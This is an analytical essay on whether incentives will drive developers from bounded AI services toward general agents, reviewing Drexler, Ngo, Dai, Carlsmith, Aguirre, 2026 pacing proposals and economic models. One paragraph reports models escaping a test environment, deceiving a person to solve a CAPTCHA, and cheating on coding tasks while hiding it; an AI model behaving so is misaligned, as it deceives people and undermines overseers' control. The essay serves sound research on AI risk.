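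Readers of Gwern's essay disagree about whether language models support his argument. In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post that endorses the essay, one reader had almost accepted his reasoning but found that the models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, which nobody had predicted. Another replied that the models had learned from text written by agents and readily produced plans, and that in June 2020 it took somebody only a few weeks to connect one to a computer's command line and try to make it autonomous. Both observations are accurate. The models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed text, without the active learning that Gwern emphasised, which weakens his second argument, but people then hurried to make them act, which supports his first. *AGI isn't just a technology* adds that an agent able to set its own subgoals is useful because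 it can work backwards from a result and break up a problem, which increases the pressure towards agency.

### Services that are too strong or too weak

To rebut Drexler, a critic has to show that a general agent would beat services that act. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, tried to show this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he argued that if each service is very powerful, it is hard to make sure each one is safe, and if each is weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

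The abilities that make the coordinating service powerful would also make it dangerous. To combine other services for any task that arises, it would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would also have to run for as long as a complicated plan takes, so the time limit meant to make a service safe might become very long. If it developed goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services as well.

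Ngo expected a design to be very uncompetitive if people had to specify each part, or even understand what it did. Developers were already getting better results by letting a system learn its own internal organisation, because nobody knows how the best forms of organisation work. He also doubted that many complex tasks would divide neatly, and thought services that needed the same mental faculties would be cheaper as one system.

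Only the half of Ngo's dilemma about weak services concerns the incentive to build a general agent. If powerful services are unsafe, Drexler's model is more dangerous than it looks, but buyers still have no reason to prefer a general agent, since the services already give them what they want. Ngo hasn't ruled out a level in between, where a service is strong enough to be useful and still limited enough to control. But the dilemma does show that Drexler needs such a level to exist and not to shift as rivals improve.

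### From adviser to chief executive

Ngo also described how a company could end up with a general agent without ordering one. In this scenario, a chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI and relies on others to carry it out. Eventually the executive can't improve on the advice or its execution and only slows the company down, so the company has no reason to keep the executive. The AIs then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and the company's owners may give it an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

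*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, suggests that the adviser might recommend the merger. A planner looks for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The planner is one of those resources and may be the best of them, so the best plan is likely to include tasks for it.

In a reply to Ngo, Shah disagreed about the executive. He distinguished quick decisions from strategic ones, much as Drexler did, and weakly expected people to keep making nearly all important decisions until AI had helped to cure cancer and end global poverty. They would use AI advice the way he used Google Maps, almost always following it but checking that the road wasn't closed. He was not very worried that companies run by AI would outcompete those run by people, because AI would do most of the thinking in both, and a person who only has to check that a plan makes sense, perhaps with the help of other services,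 need not slow the company down much.

Ngo answered that being in charge in this sense made no difference. The AI would be pursuing its own course while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a chief executive runs a company today under a board of directors. Ngo added that chief executives are about the closest humans get to being maximisers, with clear measures of success and an enormous range of possible actions. Shah replied that people have a good deal of control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal.

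Amdahl's law supports Shah's position here more than Ngo's. A board that meets six times a year takes up very little of the company's time, so dismissing it would barely speed the company up. People may therefore keep their place for a long time. But they take up so little time because they do so little, and a board that can't follow the company's reasoning will struggle to know when to press the button.

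McCluskey's essay describes an imaginary pizza company whose growth suggests why owners might set broad goals even when no rival threatens them. With up to a few hundred employees, the founder can control every policy, although this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to let others decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health, but he can still limit what they spend on long-term plans. To own businesses in many industries, he has to become an investor, and investors mostly reward companies for expected profit without following how they pursue it. The founder gives up more control as his business grows because his attention is limited, and cheaper services would not solve this unless they also took over some of his choices.

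Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, showed how a company could build an automated executive from modest parts. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs. The combined system aims to raise earnings within the law, although none of the four parts has that aim on its own. People could do some of the work as a safeguard, but Carlsmith expected pressure to replace them as the rest of the system became faster.

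Carlsmith is concerned about systems that make and carry out plans using a broad understanding of the world, including what they could do with more power. Their goals need not be open-ended. He notes that many of Drexler's arguments address agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, so both can be right. Carlsmith thinks planners with this broad understanding are attractive because so much of what people want done, from selling a product to running an experiment, involves choosing actions for their results in new situations. He is cautious about how far this argument extends, because people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need a human ability just because humans use it for the same task. He writes that it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

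### Motives that services leave unsatisfied

These arguments give reasons to expect an incentive but don't measure its size. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* was still a stub in July 2024, and its only substantive claim was that AI systems with preferences would often be commercially desirable. Some motives are also hard to value in money, because the people who have them don't want what services provide.

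Drexler reviewed his 2019 report in 2023 and wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be worth more than AI services. A commenter argued that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but that an individual who simply wants more money would put an enormous value on an agent that earns it in any way it can find, with almost no supervision. Existing economies reward people who capture wealth as well as people who create it. Drexler himself had mentioned such a money-maximiser, and the commenter's argument gives a reason somebody would buy one.

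McCluskey would not want such an agent himself, because he doubted that a human-level AI could tell a money pump that would fail gently from one that would collapse as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did in 1998, or as Bernard Madoff's fraud did. A careful owner has good reason to review a plan before anyone acts on it, and services can supply plans. But McCluskey admitted that he would probably have chosen a dangerous money pump when he was less experienced, and the commenter's argument requires only that some owners be inexperienced or reckless.

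Bargaining gives an owner another reason not to intervene. According to Gulf Times' *Two models for agentic AI*, developers can train an autonomous agent never to compromise, which leaves the other side no hope of persuading it. An AI adviser may recommend the same hard line, but everyone knows that its human client can still give in. The owner therefore gains by giving up the power to intervene, which Drexler's model preserves. But one negotiation is a bounded task, so any service that can act alone has this advantage. It would favour a general agent only if the owner had to commit in this way across everything they did.

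Military advantage matters more, because one country's choice can force another's. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that armed forces may expect an advantage over enemies who have to wait for human decisions, and that the first to act on this could start an unsafe race. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 post made the same point about speed, arguing that a rival that automates slightly more of its command can observe, decide and act before its opponent has finished deciding, so each side must be ready to automate everything. Another commenter doubted that this leads to a single brilliant machine, since officers would rather have a swarm of cheap drones whose production they can expand.

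Gwern describes how human control can weaken without a decision to abandon it. The US Air Force had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading the pilots it had to approve actions automatically. Most of this concerns quick decisions, which Drexler had already conceded to AI. A weapon that picks its own targets is dangerous, but it isn't a general agent, and military commanders have strong reasons not to want AI deciding which wars to fight. The case for a general agent therefore requires competition to push strategic decisions to AI as well. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for AI with more agency and autonomy, though they don't separate tactical systems from strategic ones.

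Services are least likely to satisfy people who want to build an agent for its own sake. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people but continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, called the creation of beings far more intelligent than people "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". Companies can use the same prestige to attract scientists, and governments can use it to display national strength. In 2023 Drexler listed bragging rights among the bad justifications for increasing the risk of catastrophe. However bad a justification they are, they can still motivate people, and no improvement in services would weaken that motive.

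Chan and colleagues also answer the objection that buyers will reject agents because they fail too often. They agree that failures are a barrier but consider it weak compared with the money and excitement behind AI, since companies have repeatedly deployed systems that didn't work. Their argument concerns systems that are more agentic than today's, meaning that people specify less of the method, intervene less, and have the system pursue a goal through longer plans. A service can become much more agentic in each of these ways without becoming a general agent.

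### Agency as a by-product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the critics' position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's website, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because doing so makes business sense, users want them and investors are excited. Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. They also argue that developers could not keep AI as a docile tool even if they wanted to, because they grow these systems through training rather than designing their behaviour piece by piece, and the systems tend to become more driven as they become more effective.

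This second claim makes the incentive much easier to satisfy. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares had argued that an AI is unlikely to succeed at long tasks unless it behaves as if it wants things, because it has to keep working towards a result when obstacles appear. If that is right, customers don't need to ask for an agent with lasting goals, because it would be enough for them to keep paying for services that can finish longer jobs, as they clearly do now.

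The AI systems in the website's examples showed initiative in pursuing small goals, but none adopted a lasting goal of its own. OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. An earlier OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight when the person asked whether it was a robot. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid that it had done so.

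One reader of Soares's earlier post objected that success at long tasks does not imply desires. Another thought that language models already want things when developers give them suitable prompts and software, and that wanting is a matter of degree. In that weak sense, a copy of Claude Code that works overnight on an experiment wants to finish it, and that want can end when the work is done.

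## The view that services only buy time or need rules beside them

Some people accept that services weaken the incentive to build a general agent, but doubt that they will weaken it enough or for long enough. They also want safeguards, such as defences ready before the first dangerous agent appears, or laws that make such an agent harder to build. Drexler partly shares this view. He argued that the practical incentives are weak, but also judged that somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, so he needed a plan in case his main argument failed.

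### Defences before agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* proposes using services to make the world hard to take over before anyone tries. The plan depends on the difference between being very capable and being more capable than everyone else. Bostrom had listed "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have, such as hacking or developing new technology, but by his definition a system has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. An agent that appeared in a world already full of equally capable services would therefore have no superpowers, however intelligent it was.

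AI services would compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulated physics would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more resources, and the organisers would look for defences that held by a wide margin. People would then build those defences before they needed them. Surveillance would set an upper limit on what any untrusted group could physically do, and security services would block the threats it revealed. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security, which would limit even a superintelligent hacker. He adds that the plan doesn't require anyone to work out how to give a general agent the right values, because the security services don't have to be such an agent.

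This asks a lot of governments. Someone would have to watch everyone who might build a dangerous agent, and have the power to stop them. Drexler calls the preparation "unopposed", which can only mean that no hostile agent is there to oppose it. Rival countries would probably oppose one another's surveillance, and a country with a lead in computer hardware might prefer to use its services for its own advantage. Drexler admits that his sketch leaves open who would set the security policies and how the world would reach the situation it describes.

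### Dai's objection

Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to prepare the defences. If services are good enough to prepare them, they should also be good enough to produce an agent. Someone could combine existing services into an agent, or use services to design one from scratch, as soon as either was possible, so agents would arrive at nearly the same time as the services. Drexler had argued that very capable services *can* come before agents, but the plan requires them to come early enough to leave time for the defences.

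In the comments under his own post, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah said he took Drexler's answer to be that nobody would bother to build the agent, because services could do any task it could. Shah didn't fully accept this, because unified agents seemed to him to work better. Dai replied that preparing defences might itself give people a compelling reason to build an agent quickly, since anyone who hoped to take over the world with one would have to do it before the defences were ready.

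Shah suspected Drexler would say that an agent built in a hurry could not take over the world, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai doubted that this was Drexler's position, because Drexler would then have had no need to discuss defences against AGI at length. The police and armed forces that dealt with people using services could deal with an agent too. Shah explained the discrepancy by saying that the early chapters of Drexler's report set out what he believed, while many of the later ones answered particular objections, including Shah's own argument that an agent trained as a whole would outperform services.

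Dai's point is a problem for Drexler's plan. The defenders need a head start only if a general agent would be much stronger than the services, but in that case ambitious people also have a good reason to build the agent quickly. The plan therefore depends on a delay when the incentive to build an agent is strongest.

### Would an agent take longer to build?

There would still be time to prepare if agents were much harder to build than services. Dai's best guess was that Drexler believed they were, because Drexler had written that AGI, unlike services, calls for conceptual breakthroughs. Shah argued in support that every existing technique produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use those techniques to make a system that pursued a goal over the very long term.

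Dai answered that it was unclear how to do many of the things comprehensive services would require, and asked why the breakthrough that makes a general agent possible should come after all the others. Drexler's own model included services for long-term strategic planning. A builder in a hurry could take one of these services, remove the part that makes its plans readable to people, and have it write plans for machines to carry out directly.

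Shah shared Drexler's intuition that the problem was harder than others but said he didn't really know why. He suggested that machine learning was good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning, and that engineers prefer to build systems from parts they can understand and predict. He conceded that a bounded planner could produce a plan that involved deceiving people or gathering power, but he thought this would be easier to deal with because the dangerous aims would be in the plan, where people could look for them, and not in the planner.

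Dai then asked whether it was fair to say that the order of arrival was an important crux and that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly for his position on it. Shah agreed that it was a crux and that the arguments were "not sufficiently strong that everyone should believe Eric's position", but he thought Drexler had given some, and he listed the relevant sections. Dai found that most of them argued only that agents would not come *before* services. The exception was a remark that an AGI agent's abilities "must be integrated into a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent". Dai couldn't see why joining a planner to a system that carries out plans should add much complexity. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, which addressed the name more than the difficulty.

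After the exchange, Dai still found one argument for a delay plausible, but noted that Drexler hadn't made it. Strategic planning might be among the last services to arrive, in which case people could use all the earlier ones to prepare. This would also require the services most useful for defence to arrive early, and Dai worried that they might not. Earlier in the discussion, Dai had suggested that crucial safety services might depend on many simpler ones, and that restricting access to the simpler ones in the meantime would be hard. Shah agreed with this too.

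Events since the exchange have favored Dai's side. Language models can now reason explicitly and write plans, and people quickly connected them to other software. But the resulting agents started out weak, so people have had some practice in controlling them. That practice is useful, but Drexler's plan assumed a period without agents.

### Months or a decade

In 2022 Peter McCluskey expected services to reach human level between a few months and ten years before human-level AI systems acquired broad goals, assuming that the leading developers were fairly responsible. Based on the history of chess, he thought Drexler's arrangement would be temporary but might last long enough to be useful. He had little idea how hard it would be to use the services to find a lasting solution.

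The estimate's wide range reflects the uncertainty, but it leaves open whether the plan could work. Ten years might be enough to design and install new defences, while a few months would barely be enough for governments to agree on who should pay for them.

McCluskey imagined a pizza company that grows to thousands of employees. By then it is superhuman in a weak sense, because it has expert knowledge in more fields than any one person, but its founder still limits its long-term plans. McCluskey took this as weak evidence that people would delay the riskiest kinds of delegation until after AI systems had become superhuman.

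McCluskey noted that companies, governments, universities and labour unions all have goals that are limited in some way, but often do more harm than he would expect from mere tools. He also thought it wasn't obvious whether investors would be more careful if companies were a new invention, with risks that were hard to judge and abilities that changed unusually fast.

### Who gets there first

The delay would be of little use if reckless developers reached powerful AI at the same time as responsible ones. Drexler assumed that responsible organisations would be well ahead, which McCluskey found plausible but considered one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. A start-up short of money or a lone programmer might be more tempted to gamble on an agent than a large company, which might be satisfied with the rapid progress that services offer.

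Drexler's own estimates of computing power made this worry worse. One of his examples was a speech recognition system that performed about as well as people while using roughly 10⁹ operations per second. If recognising speech takes about a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would correspond to about 10¹² operations per second. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would then have a thousand times the brain's capacity:

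10¹⁵ / (10⁹ × 1,000) = 1,000

His examples together suggested a ratio of at least about ten. The fraction of the brain is a guess, and one reader pointed out that the calculation covers the cost of running a trained system, not the much larger cost of training it. The cost of training therefore limits how many developers can train a system, but once somebody has trained one, many others could afford to run a copy.

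Developers could keep the most dangerous services to themselves. After rereading the report, McCluskey thought Drexler imagined that senior decision-makers would have powerful strategic planners and would probably restrict everyone else's access to them. The services left for the public might then be too limited to assemble into an agent. McCluskey observed that a driverless car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover didn't sound dangerous in combination, but he wanted better evidence than having "spent a few minutes looking for risks". Restricting access preserves part of the incentive to build a general agent, though, because people who can't use the best planner have more reason to build one.

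### Why a minority is enough

Even if services persuaded nearly everyone, the remaining few could matter a great deal. Suppose that 20 organisations are able to build a general agent, and that each has only a 5% chance of still wanting one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them wants an agent is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

The result depends on how many organisations are able to build an agent as well as on how much each of them wants to:

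| Chance that each organisation wants an agent | 5 able to build one | 20 able to build one | 100 able to build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Drexler admits that services would lower the barriers to AGI, which could offset a weaker incentive to build it. If better services cut each organisation's chance of building a general agent from 5% to 1%, but also made agents so much easier to build that 100 organisations could do it instead of 20, the overall chance that at least one would do so would hardly change. With 20 organisations, each one's chance would have to be about half a percent or less to keep the overall chance below 10%.

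These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many organisations would want a general agent if they already had comprehensive services. Real organisations also don't decide independently. They read the same research and face similar markets, so they are likely to make similar choices, which lowers the chance that at least one will want an agent. If all 20 always chose alike, that chance would be 5%. An organisation that wants an agent may also fail to build one, or may build one that does no harm. But the example shows why an argument about the typical buyer can't establish that nobody will build an agent, and why people who accept most of Drexler's case may still want laws or defences.

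### Limits on computing and liability for harm

The most detailed proposal for combining services with laws is Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre wants developers to build Tool AI, broadly defined to include some systems that act alone, and wants governments to stop them from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Tool AI can include large systems made from many parts, though Aguirre accepts, in a footnote citing Drexler's model, that these may take more engineering effort than a single large neural network. Aguirre argues that limits on computing would help by "making the safer, more transparent path also the more practical one."

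Under the proposal, no developer could put more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total into an AI model, which was more than anyone had used when Aguirre wrote, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report how much computing they used once they reached 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because very few companies make the necessary hardware. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another makes most of the chips. Security features could stop the chips from connecting to unapproved ones, or shut them down unless someone regularly renews their permission. China and the United States would each have to decide against building superintelligence, then agree on how to check that both were keeping to the limits.

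The limits on computing are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that they would stop a less powerful general agent, and relies on liability and licensing to do so. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability would be responsible for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives might be personally liable. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Licensing requirements would tighten as systems became more capable, and a court could order a developer to stop dangerous work.

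Liability directly reduces the incremental value of a general agent, because a builder who has to pay for the damage will expect a smaller profit. It works well on a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but has much less effect on an enthusiast with no money or someone who expects to be more powerful than the courts. Aguirre acknowledges that liability is not ultimately the right way to prevent very large risks, and sees it as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they prepare regulation.

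### Does the need for rules concede the point?

In Aguirre's case it largely does. If services were already the more practical choice, nobody would have to limit computing to make them so. Aguirre also says that real forces drive the race, since companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing workers, and countries fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. The limits would bind the few companies and governments that can afford enormous amounts of computing, not only hobbyists and criminals. Drexler expects these same companies and governments to be content with services.

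Still, Aguirre thinks the people who respond to these incentives are making a mistake, because they expect AGI to give them power when it would take power from them. Tools can also provide most of what people want from AI, with the help of human scientists. Aguirre admits that some medical advances would take longer and calls this a real drawback. On this view, the incentive to build AGI exists because builders misjudge what they would get, and it might shrink if they understood the danger.

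People can want a rule, though, and still think the incentive is weak. The calculation with 20 organisations shows that even a weak incentive can lead one of them to build a general agent, so people who fear only one reckless builder have good reason to want a law. A limited prohibition would be enough for them. Aguirre's proposal to hold back the whole industry makes sense only if the incentive is strong among the industry's main companies.

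Limits on computing also delay the problem more than they solve it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved as quickly, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁸ at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would begin to affect ordinary computers. Aguirre also concedes that a very capable general tool may be easy to turn into an autonomous agent, which is close to Dai's objection. He suggests making systems that are deliberately weak at planning or that avoid answering questions about what to do. Either change would make the systems less useful, which would strengthen the incentive to break the rules.

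### Slowing the developers down

Proposals from 2026 focus more on how quickly developers build AI than on what they build. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

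The statement would not itself restrict anything. Its signatories want society to have "the option to buy time", and they say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is evidence about incentives from people who experience them directly, but the pressure they describe is to advance AI quickly, not specifically to build a system with open-ended goals. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government became involved.

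In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and provide for controls on the pace of development generally.

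The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

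This rule would restrict automated AI research, a service that Drexler was content to leave largely alone. Amodei worries that this research could accelerate out of control. A rule that slows all AI development equally postpones the first dangerous agent, but it also postpones the services that would help defend against it. Anthropic's version is better designed because it forbids only research that makes future models more capable, so in principle staff could spend the two weeks using the new model to strengthen security. That is a small version of the head start Drexler wanted, and Amodei also expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

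Two weeks is not long, however. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had previously likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after reading the new essay he thought 85 was more accurate. He wants the driver to stop. Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei recommended would total 12 to 18 months.

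Amodei rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. But fear of being overtaken, the same pressure the employees described, is also a reason to keep any waiting period short. A voluntary wait also binds only the companies that choose it, and the few builders determined to have a general agent are unlikely to volunteer.

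Others object to who is making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially guided by a company that was winning the race. The November plan partly meets this objection by putting the rules into law, but the company would still have helped to write them. The law also lacks support so far. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

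### A promise to keep humans in control

The British government has proposed an international agreement that comes closer to Drexler's picture of people choosing the goals. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. EconoTimes reported in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) that the Compact would call for people to be able to intervene, for developers to report incidents and for independent experts to check safety.

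A general agent that ignored human instructions would clearly violate this principle, but an agent with an open-ended goal might not, as long as somebody could switch it off. The Compact could therefore permit the money-maximising agent that worried Drexler, provided its owner kept a working off switch and reported any accidents.

It would also be hard to tell whether countries were complying, because human control, unlike computing, has no obvious unit for inspectors to measure. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments might sign the Compact in good faith and still not know how to comply. They might also accept a weak form of control,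 like that of the Claude Code users who approved nearly every request.

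## How much more a general agent would be worth to its builder

The dispute over incentives comes down to a comparison that a builder could, in principle, make on paper. Someone has a reason to build a general agent when

G − S > C + L

G is what the builder expects to gain from the agent, and S is what the builder would gain from services instead, so G − S is the agent's incremental value. C is the extra cost of building the agent, and L is the harm the builder itself expects to suffer. The amounts need not be money. If the builder wants fame or the excitement of discovery, G includes those too.

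### What better services do to the decision

Better services raise S, which weakens the motive to build an agent, but they also lower C, which strengthens it. Suppose that G is 120 and L is 10:

| Services | S | C | G − S | C + L | Does the builder go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Good | 100 | 5 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Excellent | 110 | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |

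Moving from limited to good services cuts the agent's incremental value by two thirds. The builder still goes ahead because the cost of building has fallen by almost as much. If the cost had stayed at 40, good services would have been enough to stop the project.

The builder goes ahead when S + C is less than G − L, which is 110 here. The sum is 100 with limited services, 105 with good ones and 115 with excellent ones. Better services therefore weaken the motive only when they raise S by more than they lower C. This should eventually support Drexler's argument. If an agent always costs at least as much as the services it replaces, C can't fall below zero, and once it gets close, further improvements in services can still raise S but can barely lower C.

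That conclusion holds only if G stays at 120, but G may rise, because an agent can use services too. A service that designs better drugs for a company's scientists would design them equally well for an agent that ran the company. If excellent services raised G from 120 to 126, the incremental value would be 16 and the builder would go ahead. If every improvement raised G and S by the same amount, services would never reduce the agent's incremental value and would only make the agent cheaper.

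A general agent's extra value to its builder is whatever it adds to the services it uses, such as choosing goals without waiting for a person or avoiding handovers between systems. Drexler thinks these additions are worth very little. Gwern's argument that keeping people in the process slows it down implies that they are worth more as the services get faster.

### Harm that the builder doesn't pay for

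L includes only harm to the builder. Suppose the builder with good services expects its agent to do 1,000 of harm to other people. That harm doesn't change L, so the builder still builds the agent for a net gain of 5. A law that made the builder pay for 1% of the harm would add 10 to L, and the agent would no longer be worth building.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith was pessimistic about making builders bear the harm from losing control of AI, because most of it would fall on the long-term future, and people who don't exist yet can't sue. He did expect some of the harm to reach builders through public backlash, regulation, liability and the threat of personal injury. Accidents could also raise L over time. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have avoided human cloning mainly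 for ethical reasons. Carlsmith thought a naive analysis of incentives might have predicted that people would pursue such technologies more vigorously.

Those examples show that an apparently strong incentive can fail to produce a technology. They are less reassuring about a general agent, because a society can learn from an accident only if it survives with enough control to change course.

L is also only the builder's expectation, so a builder that is sure its agent is safe will set L close to zero, whatever the real danger. A builder could therefore weigh its own interests carefully and still build an unfriendly agent because it underestimated L.

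### Comparing an economy of tools with an economy of agents

Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND has estimated the difference in economic value between assistive and autonomous AI, though for a whole economy rather than for a builder. *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses an endogenous growth model, in which technology improves because researchers produce ideas, rather than at a rate fixed in advance. The model covers 2025 to 2045. Because many of its quantities are very uncertain, Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different random values for them (a Monte Carlo simulation).

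Sytsma compared two extremes. In "Tool World", AI assists people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems also work alone, both in research and in producing goods and services. The difference in research is:

Tool World research effort = human researchers × (1 + boost from tools)

Agent World research effort = human researchers + (AI researchers × productivity of each)

The boost from tools ranges from 10% to 90%. Each AI researcher does the work of one to 20 people, and each AI production worker does the work of one to ten. The number of AI workers grows with the stock of computing hardware, and it can grow faster starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, as computing becomes cheaper.

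Without AI, the economy grew by 1.8% a year. Tools raised this to 2.0% on average and agents to 5.8%, so the average advantage of agents over tools was 3.8 percentage points a year. The median advantage was 2.6 points. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large on average. Tools did better in about 2% of the runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were inefficient and short of computing hardware.

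The figure of 3.6 is much higher than a typical run would give. If one economy grows by 2.0% a year and another by 4.6%, the gap at the median, the faster one is about 1.65 times as large after 20 years:

(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65

A few explosive runs, some ending with an economy several orders of magnitude larger, raise the average. The 1.65 figure is a more useful guide to how strong the incentive would probably be, but the average is more relevant for anyone worried about the most ambitious builders, who may be hoping for an explosive outcome.

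### Where Drexler's services would fit

Neither figure measures how much more a general agent would be worth than Drexler's services. Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because Tool World's growth is by definition tied to the human population. Drexler's services automate research, so they do not have this limit.

Suppose a country has one million human researchers and enough hardware to run nine million AI researchers, each as productive as a person. Its research effort can't exceed that of 1.9 million people under the Tool World equation, but equals that of 10 million under the Agent World equation. Neither equation includes goals, so nine million AI researchers working on projects assigned by people would count the same as nine million that chose their own.

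The most important source of the difference between runs was the number of AI workers that each unit of hardware could support. The share of output invested in hardware and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a good deal. All three would matter just as much to someone running a large collection of services. Most of the gain Sytsma found is therefore a gain from automation, which belongs in S as well as in G.

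A services economy might still fall short of Agent World if people slowed it down. In Sytsma's runs, the gains became very large only when AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and below 25% they were marginal. Drexler's arrangement could easily pass the 90% threshold if people only chose projects and judged results, but judging the results of nine million researchers would take a great deal of work.

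*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats human verification as the main limit on growth. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while human biology keeps the cost of verifying the result high, so AI systems can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. If the paper is right, a services economy that required human checks would grow more slowly than the example of 10 million researchers implies.

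The same limit would apply to a general agent whose owner wanted its work checked. An owner could avoid the limit by not checking, but could do that with services too. An agent's advantage here is smaller than it looks, and some of it comes from the owner choosing to accept more harm in exchange for lower costs. The owner keeps that saving if the harm falls on other people, but if it falls on the owner, L rises and may cancel out the saving.

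### From the economy's gain to the builder's

Sytsma also assumes that developers know how to make agents safe and give them the intended goals, and that the economy adjusts smoothly, so the paper presents its results as an upper bound on the benefits. In the decision rule, these assumptions remove most of L and whatever part of C a careful builder would spend on safety.

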